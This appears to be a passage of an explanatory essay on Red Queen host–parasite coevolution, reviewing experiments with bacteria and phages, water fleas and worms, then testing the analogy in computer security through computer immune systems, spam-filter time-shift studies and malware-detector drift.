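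Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of fitness that comes with breadth, which grew as bacteria resisted more phages and phages infected more bacteria. Past some point, bacteria benefit more from resisting the phages that are common now than from resisting every past phage. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* describes one form this loss can take, reporting from a more recent experiment that greater resistance to phages comes with less resistance to antibiotics, and vice versa.

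If the arms race ends because resistance reduces fitness, the same bacteria and phages should not have one where resistance greatly reduces fitness from the start. Gómez and Buckling (2011) tested this in *Bacteria-Phage Antagonistic Coevolution in Soil*, marking their bacteria so that they could recover them from soil with other microbes in it. The recovered bacteria resisted phages of their own time better than phages from the past or the future, which is a sign of fluctuation. Brockhurst and colleagues explain that resistance reduces fitness more in soil, where nutrients are scarce. Buckling told The Scientist that the setting was still partly artificial because he and Gómez had added only some of the common soil bacteria and none of the single-celled predators that eat them.

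In other experiments, changing the conditions also changed the mode of coevolution. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, kept bacteria and phages in small pots of soil and stirred the soil in some of them. Stirring turned fluctuation into an arms race. Bacteria in stirred soil meet more phages, so broad resistance is more useful, and a simple mathematical model gave a similar result. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) changed the food supply instead and found that fluctuating selection decreased when food was more plentiful (*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*).

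These experiments are the best evidence that the same pair of species can coevolve in different modes. One bacterium and one phage can have an arms race in a rich broth, shift to fluctuation as costs mount, and fluctuate from the start in soil. However, the evidence comes largely from this one pair and one circle of collaborators. Hall and colleagues suggest that arms races may generally give way to fluctuation, since biologists have found such costs in many other species, but that is an extrapolation.

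### Thirty years of pond mud

Water fleas (*Daphnia magna*) lay eggs that can lie dormant in pond mud for decades, and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects and sterilises them, leaves spores that last as long. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium. The oldest layer they used was 29 to 39 years old, and each two-centimetre slice covered two to four years. They hatched the eggs, revived the parasites by letting them infect water fleas, and exposed the water fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

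Parasites from the same sediment layer as the water fleas infected 65 per cent of them, on average. Older parasites, from the layer below, infected 55 per cent, and younger ones, from the layer above, infected 57 per cent. Contemporary parasites infected a larger share than the older ones in 10 of 13 comparisons, and a larger share than the younger ones in 11. In an arms race, the younger parasites would have infected the most, so this pattern points to fluctuation, or to a chase, which would look the same over three layers.

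The effect of the time shift was only just significant overall ($P = 0.05$). It was clear in the core from which Decaestecker and colleagues took three parasite samples per layer ($P = 0.01$) and absent in the core where they had only one. They suspect that single samples vary too much to show a pattern. An earlier one-year study of water fleas at another site found no sign of coevolution.

The interpretation is also in dispute. In the simulations by Decaestecker and colleagues, the most infective parasites lived slightly later than their hosts. Contemporary parasites were the most infective only when the results were averaged over the 10 to 20 generations of water fleas in a slice of mud. Gandon and colleagues reply that averaging only makes the swings smaller, and that the pattern changed because the simulations also increased the time between samples. In their formula, contemporary parasites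 do best only if they lag the hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle and the gap between samples is neither too short nor too long. For a lag of an eighth of a cycle, the gap must be between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle. They infer that the parasite in the pond evolves more readily than its host. By the same formula, the bacteria in soil had the advantage over their phages, because they were most resistant to phages of their own time.

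Over the three decades, infection rates in same-layer pairings showed no upward or downward trend, but the parasites gained ground in the damage each infection did. Parasites from more recent layers produced more spores and reduced the water fleas' reproduction by more, and the two measures rose together with a correlation of 0.98. Decaestecker and colleagues argue that deterioration of old spores in the mud does not explain the trend, because every parasite had passed through a living host before the test.

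In a field study described in the 2025 review, a researcher collected phages every month for six months from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from their own time or shortly before. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* adds that they did worse on bacteria from four months earlier, and contrasts this with the arms races that laboratory tests more often find. In wild flax and the rust fungus that attacks it, Brockhurst and colleagues report that differences between distant populations fit an arms race, whereas short-term changes within one population look like fluctuation.

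### Sex in worms

The theory that parasites explain sexual reproduction requires that parasites and hosts evolve, and that the parasites' evolution gives sexually reproducing hosts an advantage. Morran and colleagues (2011) tested the second requirement with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in *Running with the Red Queen: Host-Parasite Coevolution Selects for Biparental Sex*. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilise their own eggs or mate with a male. Only mating (*outcrossing*) mixes two parents' genes, and a line that always fertilises itself soon becomes genetically almost uniform.

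Morran and colleagues exposed the worms to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill them. In some populations the bacterium evolved alongside the worms, and in others the worms faced an unchanging strain. Outcrossing became significantly more common where the bacterium evolved. Against the unchanging strain, outcrossing increased at first and then fell back to 20 per cent, the level in worms that had never met the bacterium, according to A Schooner of Science's *the red queen sex and nematode worms*. The blog also reports that worms with a mutation that prevented outcrossing died out after 20 generations with the evolving bacterium, while worms that could reproduce only by outcrossing never did. Exposure to a dangerous bacterium therefore maintained sex only when the bacterium kept adapting.

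Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) found the opposite with the same worm and another bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*. In the two independent experiments described in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, outcrossing males became rarer as host and parasite coevolved, then stayed at a stable, lower frequency. Males are more vulnerable to this parasite than hermaphrodites, and worms cannot outcross without males. Outcrossing may still produce offspring that are harder to infect, but the benefit is smaller if the parasite kills males before they mate. Whether parasites favour sex thus depends on details, such as this sex difference, that the green and blue model leaves out.

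### When the genes do not fit the pattern

A time-shift test measures who infects whom, but it can't identify the genes responsible. Papkou, Guzella and colleagues (2018) looked at both in *The genomic basis of Red Queen dynamics during rapid reciprocal host–pathogen coevolution*. They paired *C. elegans* with *B. thuringiensis* in 16 separate populations for 23 transfers. Each population started with 3,000 worms that varied at more than 370,000 sites in the genome and a single strain of the bacterium. Control populations were treated the same way but without the other species.

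The time-shift test gave the pattern expected of fluctuation. When worms from transfer 10 faced bacteria from transfers 1, 10 and 23, the bacteria from transfer 10 reduced egg-laying the most in 10 of the 16 populations, compared with about five expected by chance. In the reverse test, bacteria from transfer 10 also did the most harm to worms from transfer 10. Papkou and colleagues repeated the experiment with transfers 12 and 22 on 12 of the populations, and again found that worms laid the fewest eggs against bacteria from their own time.

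If the same types of worm were taking turns being common, gene variants that became more common in the first half of the experiment should have become rarer in the second. Papkou and colleagues sequenced six of the populations at transfers 1, 12 and 22. They found significant selection that was consistent across populations at 9,397 sites in the first half, but at only 441 in the second. Almost no sites reversed direction. The results don't fit an arms race well either, because most of the variants that spread early stopped partway instead of taking over the population. The biologist Jeremy Yoder called this "to be frank, a weird result" in *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up*, published in The Molecular Ecologist.

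Genetic changes in the bacteria matched the result of the time-shift test. Their toxin gene sits on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome, and a bacterium can carry several copies of it. Yoder describes how selection first favoured bacteria with more copies, and so more toxin, and later favoured those with fewer. The worms must have changed too, because worms from the middle of the experiment suffered more from the bacteria of that period than worms from the beginning or the end did. Greater toxicity to all worms could explain why those bacteria did the most harm, but not why some worms suffered more from them than others.

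Papkou and colleagues think resistance in the worms probably involves several regions of the genome. They add that the populations may have grown apart, with each adapting through different genes by the second half. Their method looked for changes the populations shared, so it would have missed changes in only one of them. With only three dates, it would also have missed any cycle that rose and fell between them. A wave in a time-shift test is good evidence that both sides have adapted to each other, but weak evidence that the same genes come and go in turn. The pond study has no sequence data of this kind, so its evidence for fluctuation comes from the test and a simulation.

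### How pairings end

Sixty rounds of laboratory transfers and three decades of sediment are long records for this research, but no record can show that a contest will never stop. Gómez and Buckling say only that fluctuation "can potentially continue indefinitely". Many observed contests do stop. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* lists a series of experiments in which bacteria and phages reached a stable state in continuous culture, with the bacteria about as numerous as they would be without phages and the phages surviving at low numbers. Its authors doubt that this counts as coevolution.

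Some contests end with the host winning. Papkou and colleagues cite time-shift experiments on single-celled algae and their viruses, in which a short series of selective sweeps ended with one generally resistant type of alga dominating the population. *Genomic data reveal links between demography and adaptation in experimental host-virus coevolution* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2019) describes a later study of a similar pairing. It followed three populations for 100 days, counting algae and viruses daily and sequencing them on 12 dates. The researchers could link the sweeps to changes in population size, which most experiments do not record in such detail.

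Environmental conditions can also drive parasites extinct. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, grew *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 with plentiful or scarce food, and with or without mixing. Phages were more likely to go extinct in mixed cultures and when food was scarce. Mixing had encouraged arms races in the soil experiment, while scarce food encourages fluctuation, so neither arms races nor fluctuation seems to protect a parasite from extinction.

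In nature, a parasite that is losing one host may move to another. Brockhurst and colleagues argue that such moves are a normal part of these conflicts and that parasite lineages unable to make them are doomed. They expect each side to evolve rapidly in one direction just after a move, since the parasite is poorly adapted to its new host and the host has never faced it. A possible human example is the gene for granulysin, which carries one of the strongest signs of selection in our lineage. It is associated with resistance to the tuberculosis bacterium, which emerged in people after they began to live in cities.

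## How do security researchers use the idea, and where does the comparison fail?

Programmers have spoken of computer viruses since the early 1980s, but for a long time they used biological terms only for attacks, while defences had names such as firewall, scanner and patch. In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico began to borrow from biological defences too, and tried to build an immune system for computers.

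### Computer immune systems

An animal's immune system can recognise germs it has never met. It produces cells that carry random detectors, destroys those that react to the body's own tissue, and keeps the rest, which react mostly to foreign matter. In 1994 Forrest and her colleagues used the same procedure, called *negative selection*, to find files that a virus had altered. In *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis* (2007), her collaborator Anil Somayaji concedes that on a single computer the method had no clear advantage over storing a checksum for each file (a short code that changes whenever the file does).

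A second project went better. In 1996 the group recorded short sequences of requests that a program makes to the operating system in normal use, and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of a break-in. The method caught many kinds of attack with few false alarms. Other researchers then devised *mimicry attacks*, which do damage using only normal-looking sequences. Detectors that resist mimicry generally catch fewer attacks or raise more false alarms. This was a small case of coevolution, although it took place in published papers.

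*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (1997) lists the features of immunity that Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest thought worth copying, including diversity, disposable parts and having no component that the others must trust. Many operating systems now use diversity by randomising how they lay out programs in memory. Disposability was not widely adopted, because a body can lose thousands of cells with little effect, while one corrupted bit can crash a computer. By 2007 Somayaji had concluded that security had borrowed very few ideas from nature, and that biological terms in a new paper were generally a sign of poor research.

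### Somayaji's case against running faster

The immune-system work copied the defences of a single organism, whereas Somayaji's *How to Win an Evolutionary Arms Race* (2004) considered the contest between attackers and defenders. Software makers were updating their products automatically, sometimes without asking the user, to keep up with malware writers. Somayaji thought these updates would bring short-term relief but soon stop being effective. He also thought attackers would inevitably take over the update systems, making them extremely dangerous. People would therefore need a different, perhaps radically different, way of securing their computers if they wanted to go on using the Internet.

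His 2007 paper gives a reason to doubt that defenders can win on speed. Bacteria reproduce every 20 minutes and humans every 20 years, so a host that relied on its own reproduction to keep up would lose. He asked what would happen to patches and virus signatures (the patterns scanners use to recognise known malware) if attacks became 10 or 100 times as frequent.

The 2004 forecast was half right: attackers have exploited automatic updates, but updating has not become useless. Garfinkel (2006), in *The Evil Side of Automatic Software Updates*, also warned that weak update mechanisms could help attackers, and in 2020 attackers hid malware in a legitimate, signed update from SolarWinds, a maker of network monitoring software. Soma-notes' *EvoSec 2025W Lecture 1* (2025), from a course that Somayaji teaches, still lists automated patches among the state-of-the-art defences, though it adds that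 a competent attacker could get past them all.

### Figures of speech and working models

Most security writers who mention the Red Queen use it as a figure of speech. The blog post *Red Queen Races* (2009) describes malware as having coevolved with detection, and Miessler (2016) draws the parallel in *How the Red Queen Applies to Information Security* after reading a popular book on evolution. In *The Eternal Cycle of Cybersecurity*, Zeltser advises firms to aim for equilibrium instead of victory, and says that a firm blocking every attack is spending too much. This may be sensible advice, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular contest is a Red Queen contest. Security writers also call almost any back-and-forth an "arms race", including contests that biologists would call fluctuation or a chase.

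Catalin Cosoi of the antivirus company Bitdefender made a more detailed comparison in a trade journal article, *On the cusp of evolutionary change* (2013). The virus is a parasite, the antivirus program is a helpful guest, and the operating system is the host of both. All three compete for processing power, memory and data. The host tolerates both guests because doing so takes fewer resources than building better defences of its own, and too much security would be wasteful. This balance can last a long time while traits drift back and forth, until a burst of change replaces it with a new one. Cosoi suspected that cloud services and encryption were about to cause such a burst.

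His example is Obad, an Android program that used an unknown bug to block its own removal. Antivirus programs on Android had no more permissions than other applications, so almost none could remove it. Their makers found a workaround, and Android's developers fixed the bug. This is one round of adaptation, and the host, Android, did part of the work. He asserts the equilibrium without demonstrating it, and he is an employee of a company whose business depends on antivirus software keeping its niche.

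Mazurczyk, Drobniak and Moore (2016), in *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology*, tried to build a full ecological vocabulary for cybersecurity. Programs are "cyber-organisms", the network is their environment, and information takes the place of energy in the food chain. They hope this will let researchers apply the mathematics of ecology to networks, but they mainly offer a set of definitions. Researchers also disagree about the roles, since Mazurczyk and colleagues make the attacker the predator and the defender the prey, whereas for Cosoi the antivirus program is the predator and the virus hides from it.

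*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) bases a model on distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which someone takes over many computers and uses them to flood a target with traffic until it cannot serve its users. Attackers vary their tactics, drop the ones that fail and modify the ones that work, which O'Reilly and colleagues think is close enough to evolution for their model. The number of machines in Mirai, a notorious network of hijacked computers, rose before an attack, fell sharply when defenders repelled it, and grew again once the attackers had adapted. Across denial-of-service attacks generally, the number of attacks and the spread of their sizes barely changed over time, but the methods did change, a pattern that O'Reilly and colleagues call Red Queen-like.

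A flat count is weak evidence by itself, because steady demand for attacks or a steady number of people able to launch them could also produce it.

The RIVALS software keeps one population of attacks and another of defences, both assembled from a list of permitted operations. In each round it tests attacks against the current defences, keeps and recombines the successful attacks, adds random changes, and then does the same for the defences. An attack's score depends on which defences it meets, so the program has no fixed measure of quality. As a result, the populations may cycle through the same strategies, one side may become so strong that the other cannot improve, or a population may lose the ability to beat opponents it used to beat. Programmers often reduce these problems by keeping an archive of past opponents. A simulation like this can reveal attacks that a network designer had not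 considered, but it cannot show that real attackers behave like the simulated ones.

### Matching the parts

| In biology | In security | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Defender | Users, operating-system makers and security firms share the role, and most users do not write their own defences |
| Parasite | Attacker | The program can disappear while its author writes another |
| Genotype | Code | People change code on purpose, and can copy any part of it into an unrelated program |
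| Fitness | Profit | Spies and vandals want other things, and the defender's losses need not equal the attacker's gains |
| Generation | Release cycle | Releases have no fixed length, and one update can replace a whole population of defences at once |

Genotype is the hardest biological term to match in security. Mazurczyk and colleagues treat programs as the organisms and people partly as an "evolutionary force" that alters them, but in nature no one rewrites a parasite's genes to target a particular host. It seems better to regard people and their software together as what adapts. Somayaji similarly writes in lecture notes that computer systems are not robust under evolutionary pressure but that "computer systems + people are". Willard, who worked at the US National Security Agency, also argues in *Understanding the Co-Evolution of Cyber Defenses and Attacks to Achieve Enhanced Cybersecurity*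 that technical features alone look like an arms race, and that coevolution becomes visible only when the analyst includes human motives.

Profit is a reasonable proxy for fitness when the attackers are criminals. Corman (2006), then at Internet Security Systems, dated the shift in hackers' motives "from glory to profit" to around 2005. But more profit for one side need not mean less for the other. Brian Hayes, in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), remarks that a filter sorts mail without destroying it, and that somebody must be finding interesting offers in the spam folder. If so, a reliable filter would suit both spammers and the people who don't want to see their messages.

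### Opponents who are not parasites

Unlike parasites, attackers and defenders can plan ahead. In *The Future of Biologically-Inspired Security*, Somayaji, Locasto and Feyereisl (2007) describe a workshop debate about this difference. Some participants held that evolved attackers are easier to repel because no intelligence guides them, while others replied that human diseases can look quite malevolent. They reached no consensus. Planning does affect timing, since the parasites in the two-type model always respond late, but an attacker can prepare for next year's defence or hold an attack in reserve, and a defender can randomise on purpose. However, planning does not end the contest as long as the opponent can plan too.

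Defenders also share their fixes. A water flea can pass its resistance only to its descendants, whereas a security firm can send a new signature to all its customers on the same day, so resistance spreads without natural selection. Attackers copy and sell their tools in much the same way, and bacteria also pass genes to unrelated cells, so sharing mostly speeds up the contest. It also creates a weakness for defenders, because customers with the same protection have the same gaps (discussed in a later section).

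Attackers can buy the defender's product and test against it before they release anything. Moni, Salahudeen and Somayaji (2014), in *The Malware Author Testing Challenge*, asked whether a firm should therefore hide some of what it knows. In their game, the firm gives each copy of its product a random share $c$ of the exploits it can recognise. The attacker makes a piece of malware at random, discards it if her own copy detects it, and otherwise releases it. The firm's payoff is

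$$U(c)=u_z\,\omega+u_r\,c+u_c\,c(1-c)+u_s(1-c)^2$$

where $\omega$ is the amount of exploits unknown to the firm, relative to the known ones. The four payoffs are for an unknown exploit ($u_z$), malware that the attacker discards ($u_r$), malware that the victim's copy catches ($u_c$), and malware that the firm could have recognised but both copies miss ($u_s$). With $\omega=0.1$ and payoffs of −10, 0.05, 1 and −3, the best share is about 88 per cent. Some of the malware that passes the attacker's test then fails on the victim's machine.

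The gain is modest, since the payoff rises from −0.95 at full coverage to about −0.89. However, the formula assumes that an attacker who discards a piece of malware gives up, whereas one who can easily make more would try again. If she keeps trying until something passes, and the firm cares about the average damage per release, the firm does best on the same figures by hiding about 43 per cent. The right amount of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how persistent attackers are. Moni and colleagues acknowledge that hiding also spoils independent product tests. Bacteria cannot test themselves against a copy of a host's immune system, so this part of the contest has no close biological parallel.

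Defenders can discard a design and start again, whereas evolution works by modifying what already exists. Evans (2004), in *What Biology Can (and Can't) Teach us about Security*, notes that nature can take millions of years to solve a known security problem. The Belfer Center's *How Big Data and Network Monitoring Can Restore the Advantage to Defenders* blames barriers such as firewalls for starting an arms race, and proposes networks whose operators expect intruders and watch for them inside. Such changes cost money and break old software, which is why Cosoi expected operating systems to tolerate their parasites. A successful redesign can end a contest, as later sections discuss for cryptography.

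Finally, police can remove attackers by arresting them, and better defences can drive attackers out by making attacks unprofitable. But Ekblom (1999), in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, reminds crime-prevention officers that offenders whom they block may change their methods or targets, much as a parasite that is losing one host may move to another. Hayes expected spam to persist like an endemic disease, as "a low-grade fever", though he also describes the hope that filters will improve until spam no longer pays, which Bill Gates predicted would happen by 2006.

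### What survives

The reply to these objections is that coevolution does not need genes or blind mutation. It needs only variation among attacks and defences, selection of the ones that work, and some way of retaining them. O'Reilly and colleagues make roughly this argument for denial-of-service attacks. The reply works well for planning, sharing and testing, which change how quickly each side adapts and to which version of its opponent. It works less well for redesign and the removal of attackers, which can change the available moves or eliminate one side. Variation, selection and retention also show only that two sides can coevolve. Their contest could end in a standstill or a lasting win for one side, or both could keep adapting without either gaining on the other, so the Red Queen hypothesis needs separate evidence.

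Some of its predictions still apply to security, and researchers can check them:

- A side that stops adapting should lose ground. A researcher can freeze a spam filter and run it on later mail, or carry out a full time-shift test with filters and spam from many dates. Software is easier to store than pond mud.
- The rate of successful attack should stay roughly level while the methods change. Both halves need measuring, because a level rate could also mean that nobody is adapting.
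- Attackers should concentrate on common systems, so that rare ones suffer fewer attacks than their share of users would suggest.
- Old attacks should return where defenders have dropped the protection against them. This should happen less often than in bacteria, because keeping an old signature usually costs far less than carrying a resistance gene. It could still happen where old rules cause false alarms or slow the machine down. Attackers can store an old program indefinitely, so chance is unlikely to eliminate it.

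Predictions about timing carry over less well. A biologist can estimate the length of a cycle from generation times and the strength of selection, but neither has a stable counterpart in security, where defenders can release an update at any time and police may arrest the attackers.

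## Do spam and malware change the way the model predicts?

Researchers have tested spam filters from one year on mail from another, and malware detectors in much the same way. These tests clearly show that old defences become less effective, but it is much harder to tell from the results whether attackers succeed as often as they used to.

### Old filters on new spam

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter with published rules. Each rule checks a message for one sign of spam, such as a misspelt "Viagra", and adds points if the sign is there. The filter marks a message as spam when its points pass a threshold, usually five. Between 2002 and 2010 the developers released 25 versions, adding rules for new tricks and removing rules that no longer seemed useful.

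In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran each of six filter releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from March 1998 to February 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter collects at trap addresses that receive no ordinary mail. The design is in effect a time-shift test, with filters as one population and spam as the other.

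Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of each release's new rules an average message triggered. The count peaked in the year of the release and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. They then compared the full sets of rules to find which release matched each message best. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six for more than 65 per cent of the spam of 2006 but less than 30 per cent of the spam of 2007.

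That drop probably exaggerates how quickly the filter aged. The developers of the 2009 release had seen the spam of 2007, so release 3.2.0 could lose first place without catching any less. The archive's mail from 2006 is also unusual. Wang, Irani and Pu report in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* that one of Guenter's traps took in a large and growing volume of mail that year, most of it duplicates, and that he later disabled it. If the duplicates happened to be easy for release 3.2.0 to catch, they raised its share for 2006. Other releases show the same pattern in other years, so the pattern is probably real, but the size of this drop may be overstated.

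Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases would have flagged them. The table gives the percentage of each group that each release flagged. The last column weights the groups by size.

| Release | Classic spam (41% of messages) | Common from about 2004 (36%) | Growing from 2007 (12%) | Mostly before 2002 (11%) | All spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 57 | 7 | 18 | 17 | 30 |
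| July 2003 | 79 | 6 | 20 | 15 | 39 |
| June 2004 | 83 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 35 |
| June 2005 | 88 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 44 |
| January 2007 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 80 |
| June 2009 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 87 |

On classic spam, such as plain advertisements for pills, the filters improved almost steadily, as defenders do in an arms race. On other kinds of spam, some newer releases missed messages that older ones caught. The 2009 release flagged none of the early spam, while the 2002 release had flagged 17 per cent of it. The January 2007 release flagged none of the kind that was about to spread, although the two oldest releases would have caught about a fifth of it. The rise in the last column is partly an effect of the archive, where most messages come from the later years because spam volumes grew.

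Filter writers seem to have added new rules for each kind of spam only after it made up about a tenth of the total. If so, this is negative frequency-dependent selection with the usual roles reversed. A rule has to match a message as a parasite has to match its host, so the spammer is in the host's position and gains from being rare.

The evidence that old tricks came back is weaker. The 2009 release dropped 253 of the 636 rules in release 3.2.0. In 2010, the share of spam that the older release matched best rose again, to more than 15 per cent, and Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed the missing rules. But the archive covered only two months of 2010. Some of this spam may also never have gone away. Guerra and colleagues find several generations of spam in every year, and they think some spammers keep using old bulk-mail software.

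The experiment also covers only one filter, and only its rules about a message's content. Guerra and colleagues turned off the rules that consult blacklists of senders, because nobody had kept the old lists. A spammer can reword a message easily but has less freedom to change the network it comes from, so the experiment leaves out the defences that are hardest to dodge. The filter would have flagged more spam with those rules turned on. The test included no legitimate mail, so it can't show whether a release caught more spam by blocking more good messages.

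### Tricks that died out and tricks that stayed

In 2006 Pu, a co-author of the fifteen-year study, and Webb used SpamAssassin's rules to track individual spam tricks over time. Of 495 rules, 48 per cent detected tricks that died out, 13 per cent detected tricks that persisted even though filters looked for them, and 39 per cent showed a mixed or erratic history.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages from South African mail servers and found 51, 31 and 18 per cent. In both studies about half of the tricks disappeared, but the results for the rest differ. Pu and Webb had not published their exact method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. They also used a later version of the filter. Their formula counts a trick as extinct even if it hardly ever appeared, which probably inflates that group.

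Guerra and colleagues compared how common each spamming trick was before and after a SpamAssassin release introduced a rule to detect it. Most became rarer. Spam with a faulty Outlook message number fell from 23 to 1 per cent of messages, and subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13 to 1 per cent. Other tricks became more common, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1 to 5 per cent.

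Five of the ten persistent tricks that Guerra and colleagues list involve the greeting a mail computer uses to introduce itself to another, such as a numerical address. In those years spammers were moving to networks of hijacked home computers, which often give odd greetings. The move probably helped spammers more than the rules hurt them, because matching one rule adds only a few points to a message's score and doesn't block the message by itself.

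Spam sent to Microsoft's Hotmail service showed the same split within a single year. In 2003, 5 per cent of it spelled out ordinary letters in HTML codes, which look normal on the screen but hide the word from a simple filter. This trick had only one form and legitimate mail rarely uses it, so it was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had vanished. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible HTML tags rose from 7 to 15 per cent. There are many ways to insert such tags, some of them hard to detect, so spammers can keep changing the trick as filters learn each form, as prey keep moving in a chase.

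A trick's decline after detection does not prove that detection caused it. Developers write a rule when a trick is at its most common, and its use is likely to fall from that peak anyway. The HTML tricks that Pu and Webb studied began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin's rules for them first appeared in June 2004, so those rules can't have started the decline. Other filters had already begun to look for such tricks, so detection may still have caused it.

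### How quickly does spam change?

Terry Sullivan thought most people overestimated the speed of the contest. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to an anti-spam research list, he reported on about 2,500 spam messages from two and a half years. He found that spam changes "*very* slowly", and the most volatility he found was short bursts of change between long periods of calm.

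Guerra and colleagues report that he reached this conclusion by scoring the messages with SpamAssassin's rules and reducing the results to two combined variables. The variable that accounted for 70 per cent of the information in the scores hardly changed over time, while the one that accounted for 16 per cent did.

The messages came from the mailbox of one man, Juntunen. He told the developers of another spam filter that he had kept all his spam since late 2000, about 12,000 messages by then, and that Sullivan had analysed it (Juntunen, 2004). Relying on one mailbox matters less than it might, because Sullivan's group had also compared several collections and found that everyone gets much the same spam.

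Using a single SpamAssassin release is a bigger problem. A filter can't detect a trick for which it has no rule, so Sullivan would have missed some of what was new in the spam. The period matters too. Guerra and colleagues suspect that spam changed more slowly before 2002, because in the years before the October 2002 release came out, spammers were already using several of the tricks it looked for, but they had no older release to compare it with.

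The words in spam changed much faster than the construction tricks. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett examined one archive of spam from 2002, week by week. Words such as "free" and "click" recurred, while "Nigeria" and "Lagos" surged in one week with a money-transfer scam. He concluded that spam is a mixture of constant, periodic and one-off material. Many of these changes had nothing to do with filters. The Nigerian messages declined after police arrested the people behind them, and many messages in April 2003 advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men.

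Wang and colleagues followed the Spam Archive to 2013, when it held 5.1 million messages. Links were most common in 2004, 2008 and 2012, with low points in 2006 and 2011. Most spam was plain text before 2003, about half was until 2010, and over 80 per cent was in the first half of 2013. The most common subject changed more often after 2004, and some subjects returned, including business news and offers of free products.

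This looks like the fluctuating mode, in which old types come back, but the resemblance is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues did not test filters, so they can't show that a format returned because defenders had stopped looking for it. A spammer might bring back business news because it sells.

### What reached the inbox

Spam rose from about 10 per cent of all email in 1998 to as much as 80 per cent in 2007. Most of it never reached anyone, and the typical user found it a tolerable annoyance, while filter makers and spammers both used increasingly sophisticated methods. Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail, and used their answers to retrain its filters.

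Whether the score is steady depends on what one measures. At 10 per cent, there is one spam message for every nine good ones, and at 80 per cent there are four for every one, which is 36 times as many. If users saw the same ratio of spam to good mail in both years, a spam message's chance of getting through must have fallen to a thirty-sixth of what it was. The score would then be steady for users, but spammers would succeed less often per message and make up for it by sending more. Sending more is cheap, so they could do this for a long time.

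Tests run under TREC, a research programme that the US government supports, give the most direct evidence on the filters. The testers ran old and new learning filters on old and new mail, and a filter's performance had no material connection with the age of the mail. So spam had apparently not become harder to recognise. Yet filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old, and at Hotmail, spammers adapted within a week to techniques that had worked well on years of past mail. These findings are close to what the Red Queen hypothesis predicts, since the filters had to keep learning to do as well as before.

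They describe the mid-2000s, however, and the Spam Archive studies end in 2013, before spammers could use language models to write their messages. A language model can word every message differently, which should weaken rules that look for particular phrases, but it doesn't disguise the computer that sends the message.

### Malware detectors and the passage of time

A detector that learns from examples of malware faces the same difficulty. The programs it has to judge come to differ from those it learned from, which researchers call *concept drift*. For years, published tests hid this problem because researchers usually shuffled their programs, trained the detector on nine tenths of them and tested it on the rest. The detector had therefore already seen malware from the same period as the programs it was tested on.

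Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this flattered the results, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. They scored detectors with the standard $F_1$ measure,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged apps that really are malware and $R$ is the share of malware that the detector flags. One well-known detector scored 0.91 on shuffled apps, but only 0.58 when it learned from the apps of 2014 and faced those of 2015 and 2016. Another fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

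Pendlebury and colleagues also ran the test backwards, with detectors judging malware older than their training examples. The two detectors scored 0.76 and 0.49, lower than in the shuffled test but higher than on newer malware. In a pure arms race, a detector trained on later malware would lose nothing on earlier malware. Some of the loss suggests that the programs also changed without escalating, as in a chase.

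A detector that performs better today may not stay effective for longer. Over the two test years, a deep-learning system had the highest average score of the three detectors, 0.64, although the detector that averaged 0.58 had beaten it in the first few months. Both used the same information about each app.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the period to 2025, using just over a million Android apps. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best detector scored 97 on apps from those two years, 59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from 2 per cent to 51 per cent and then 64 per cent over the same three periods.

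False alarms fell at the same time, from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent. The old detector was therefore classifying new malware as harmless, not flagging everything unfamiliar.

The decline was uneven. The scores for the two later periods had a standard deviation of more than 25 points across years and repeated runs, so a detector's age alone predicts its performance poorly. Part of the variation comes from the data, since Haque and colleagues could find less malware for some years, and $F_1$ falls when malware is scarce. Scarcity does not have this effect on the share of malware missed.

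According to *FARM* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some malware families drift so little that detectors for them may not need updating. Ordinary software also changes as Android adds features and developers adopt new habits, so malware authors do not cause all of the drift.

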